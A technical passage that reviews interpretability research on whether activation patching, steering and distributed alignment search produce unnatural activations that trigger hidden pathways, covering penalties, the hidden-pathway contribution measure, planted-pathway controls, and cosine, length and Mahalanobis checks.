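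One alternative is to move activations along the curve or surface on which the natural ones lie, as *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) does. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), steering in a straight line tended to give predictions that didn't fit the intended distribution, while steering along the curve kept them much closer to it.

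### Harmless and pernicious shifts

An unnatural activation is harmless if what makes it unnatural doesn't affect the rest of the network. Suppose the next layer uses only the sum of two coordinates. Adding 1 to the first and subtracting 1 from the second changes nothing downstream, however rare the new pair is. Or suppose the later layers use only the sign of the second coordinate, and the natural pairs are (1, 1) and (5, 5). A patch that produces (5, 1) creates a new combination but doesn't change the output. Grant and colleagues call such shifts harmless, but only relative to a particular claim. The first shift would still mislead a researcher studying how each coordinate contributes to the sum.

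A pernicious shift activates a part of the network that is silent on natural inputs. In their example, an activation has four coordinates and feeds three units:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄).

The network answers "A" if the units' activations add up to more than zero and "B" otherwise. Each class has two natural activations. The average for A minus the average for B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and the researcher adds this vector to the B activations to turn them into A activations.

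| Activation | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B after the patch: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B after the patch: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both answers change to A, but in the first case the change comes entirely from u₃, which no natural activation switches on. Someone who looked only at the answers would wrongly conclude that the added vector works through the network's usual way of recognising A.

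The altered activation can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third answer, C, whose score depends partly on u₃ and partly on a number supplied by the context. When that number is 0.9, the patched network answers C, although no natural activation would lead to C at that value. A test at 0.5 would miss this effect because the patched network still answers A there.

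They also move the patched activation to the nearest mixture of the two natural A activations and find that the network no longer answers A. They take this to confirm that the patch worked only because it was unnatural. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the nearest mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two A activations, and all three units are zero there. The network would classify this average as B. Averaging natural activations therefore doesn't guarantee that the network will treat the result as natural, which is also a problem for mean ablation.

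### Training interventions to stay close

Grant and colleagues reduce the shift in DAS by adding a penalty to its training. For each intervention, they collect natural activations from inputs where the variables already have the values that the intervention is meant to produce. Write h* for the average of these activations and ĥ for the altered activation. The penalty is

½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½cos(ĥ, h*),

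where the cosine is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction. DAS then minimises its usual loss plus ε times this penalty. In an experiment on a 7-billion-parameter language model, small values of ε moved the altered activations closer to the natural ones without reducing the share of interventions that gave the predicted answer.

The researchers also trained DAS with a version of the penalty alone, on a small network with artificial activations and ten classes. The distance from the natural activations was 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS, and both methods were right more than 99% of the time. Directions learned with the penalty also worked better on classes left out of training. Across 30 runs, a larger distance in training was associated with lower accuracy on those classes.

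The penalty shrinks both harmless and pernicious shifts, but Grant and colleagues say that a small shift can still activate a hidden pathway. They do not resolve how to tell harmless shifts from pernicious ones in a real network, where nobody knows in advance which pathways are hidden.

### Planting hidden pathways

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, got around this by adding hidden pathways themselves. They used GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B, which range from 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The main tasks were choosing between "is" and "are" and between "he" and "she". The added pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so they didn't change the models' normal answers, but an intervention could activate them. Liu and Chen could then repeat an intervention with the pathways switched off to see whether its success had depended on them.

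Their measure of such dependence, hidden-pathway contribution (HPC), doesn't require knowing where the pathways are. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on natural prompts and record the range of each later neuron for each answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% of values at each end.
2. Carry out the intervention and record the margin m by which the model prefers its new answer.
3. Repeat the intervention while forcing every later neuron to stay within its natural range for that answer, and record the new margin m′.
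4. Divide the lost margin by m₀, the median margin on natural prompts: HPC = max(0, m − m′)/m₀.

If m is 5, m′ is −1 and m₀ is 4, the HPC is 1.5. This means the intervention relied on out-of-range activity for more than a typical natural margin, which is the threshold the researchers used.

They applied this test to more than 50,000 successful interventions, including whole-activation patches, mean differences and DAS, in models without planted pathways. For every method, model and task, at most 0.8% of the successes exceeded the threshold. This is good evidence that the shifts Grant and colleagues found are usually harmless in simple tasks like these, at least judging by single neurons.

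The planted pathways served as a positive control, a test on cases where the answer is known. In three of the four kinds, the pathway pushed individual neurons out of their natural range or switched on new ones, and the test caught 80% to 94% of the successes that depended on the pathway. The fourth kind spread its effect over 128 neurons and kept each one within its range, so that only the combination was unnatural, and the test caught at most 2.6%. The 0.8% figure is therefore almost no evidence about unnatural combinations, which patching only some coordinates tends to create. A version of the test that also moved later activations towards nearby natural ones did better in several cases but was no better than chance for pronouns in Qwen2.5-7B.

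The choice of intervention matters too. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with detectable planted pathways, 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task depended mostly on those pathways. DAS searches for any intervention that changes the answer, and the planted pathways were often easier to use than the model's own. In GPT-2, a penalty on unnatural activity in later layers cut the share of successes that depended on planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%, while DAS's success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%.

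The researchers also ran DAS on unmodified models, excluding the direction it had originally found and the directions along which activations vary most. When they excluded one or four of those high-variance directions, about 30% of the successes on "is" and "are" in Qwen2.5-7B exceeded the threshold. None of the 2,232 comparable successes in Pythia-6.9B did. The researchers call the Qwen cases candidates because later layers may compensate when neurons are forced back into range, which would distort the measure.

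The study did not test common practices such as zero ablation, mean ablation, or steering vectors as long, relative to natural changes, as those of Shih and colleagues. It forced only neurons at the last word back into range, not attention, and covered only every second layer in the two largest models. The threshold also misses some small effects. For example, if m is 2, m′ is −1 and m₀ is 4, the answer depends entirely on out-of-range activity, but the HPC is only 0.75.

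### Comparing direction and length

Most researchers will want a simpler method than planting pathways, such as comparing altered activations with natural ones. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) did this in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, a study of how language models rate their own answers. Their main model, Gemma 3 27B, answered trivia questions and then chose a confidence level, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The researchers wanted to know whether the model works out its confidence when asked or has already stored it by the end of the answer.

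In one experiment, they replaced the words of the answer with an average, and the stated confidence collapsed. Restoring a single activation from the normal run, the one in layer 25 at the line break just after the answer, recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the one at the next token recovered none. In another experiment, they copied the activation at the line break from a question where the model was unsure to one where it was confident, and the stated confidence fell. To control for the disruption that any foreign activation might cause, they also copied between two questions where the model was confident. Both results suggest that the model stores its confidence at the line break.

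Kumaran and colleagues checked whether the interventions had produced activations unlike the model's natural ones. They calculated the cosine between the altered and original activations, which measures how similar their directions are, and the ratio of their lengths. They then compared these with the same measures for pairs of natural activations from 3,000 questions. The table gives the results at the line break in layer 25. Where there are two values, the first is for steering towards high confidence and the second towards low confidence.

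| Comparison | Cosine | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pairs, middle 90% | 0.998 to 1.000 | 0.90 to 1.10 |
| Mean ablation | 0.999 | 0.995 |
| Weaker steering | 0.999, 0.999 | 0.96, 1.04 |
| Stronger steering | 0.992, 0.994 | 0.91, 1.10 |

The paper describes all the interventions as within the natural range, but the cosines for the stronger steering fall below it. Natural activations at this position all point in nearly the same direction, so the gap in cosine is small, but the angle doubles from about 3.6 degrees (a cosine of 0.998) to about 7.3 degrees (0.992). The main conclusion doesn't depend on the stronger steering, since the other interventions also changed the stated confidence. The researchers' control is more informative than the range because the same interventions moved the activation at the next token about as far without changing the stated confidence. That makes general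 disruption an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out a hidden pathway that only the line break can trigger.

Cosine and length can look normal for an activation that no input would produce. Suppose the natural activations are (100, 5, 5) and (100, −5, −5), which have a cosine of 0.990. Changing the last coordinate of the first gives (100, 5, −5), which has the same length and a cosine of 0.995 with the original, higher than that of the other natural activation. But the last two coordinates always have the same sign in natural activations, and a later unit that computes max(0, h₂ − h₃) would go from 0 to 10.

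The Mahalanobis distance can detect this, because it takes account of how coordinates vary together. With μ for the mean of the natural activations and Σ for their covariance matrix, the distance of an activation a is

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)).

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score text, flags patched activations with D above 2 by default. That threshold has to grow with the number of coordinates, since an ordinary draw from a 100-coordinate normal distribution has a D of about 10. The library then labels a flagged activation pernicious if the patch produces at least a tenth of the effect being explained. But a large effect may only mean that the patch changed something the model uses.

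Measuring how far an altered activation is from natural ones at the layer where the intervention takes place can't show what later layers do with it. When Liu and Chen tried to separate genuine successes from those that depended on planted pathways, the Mahalanobis distance gave inconsistent results. Distance to the nearest natural activation did worse than chance on the pronoun task in all four models, because the successes that depended on planted pathways tended to lie closer to natural activations than the genuine ones did. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small change alter the decision, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.
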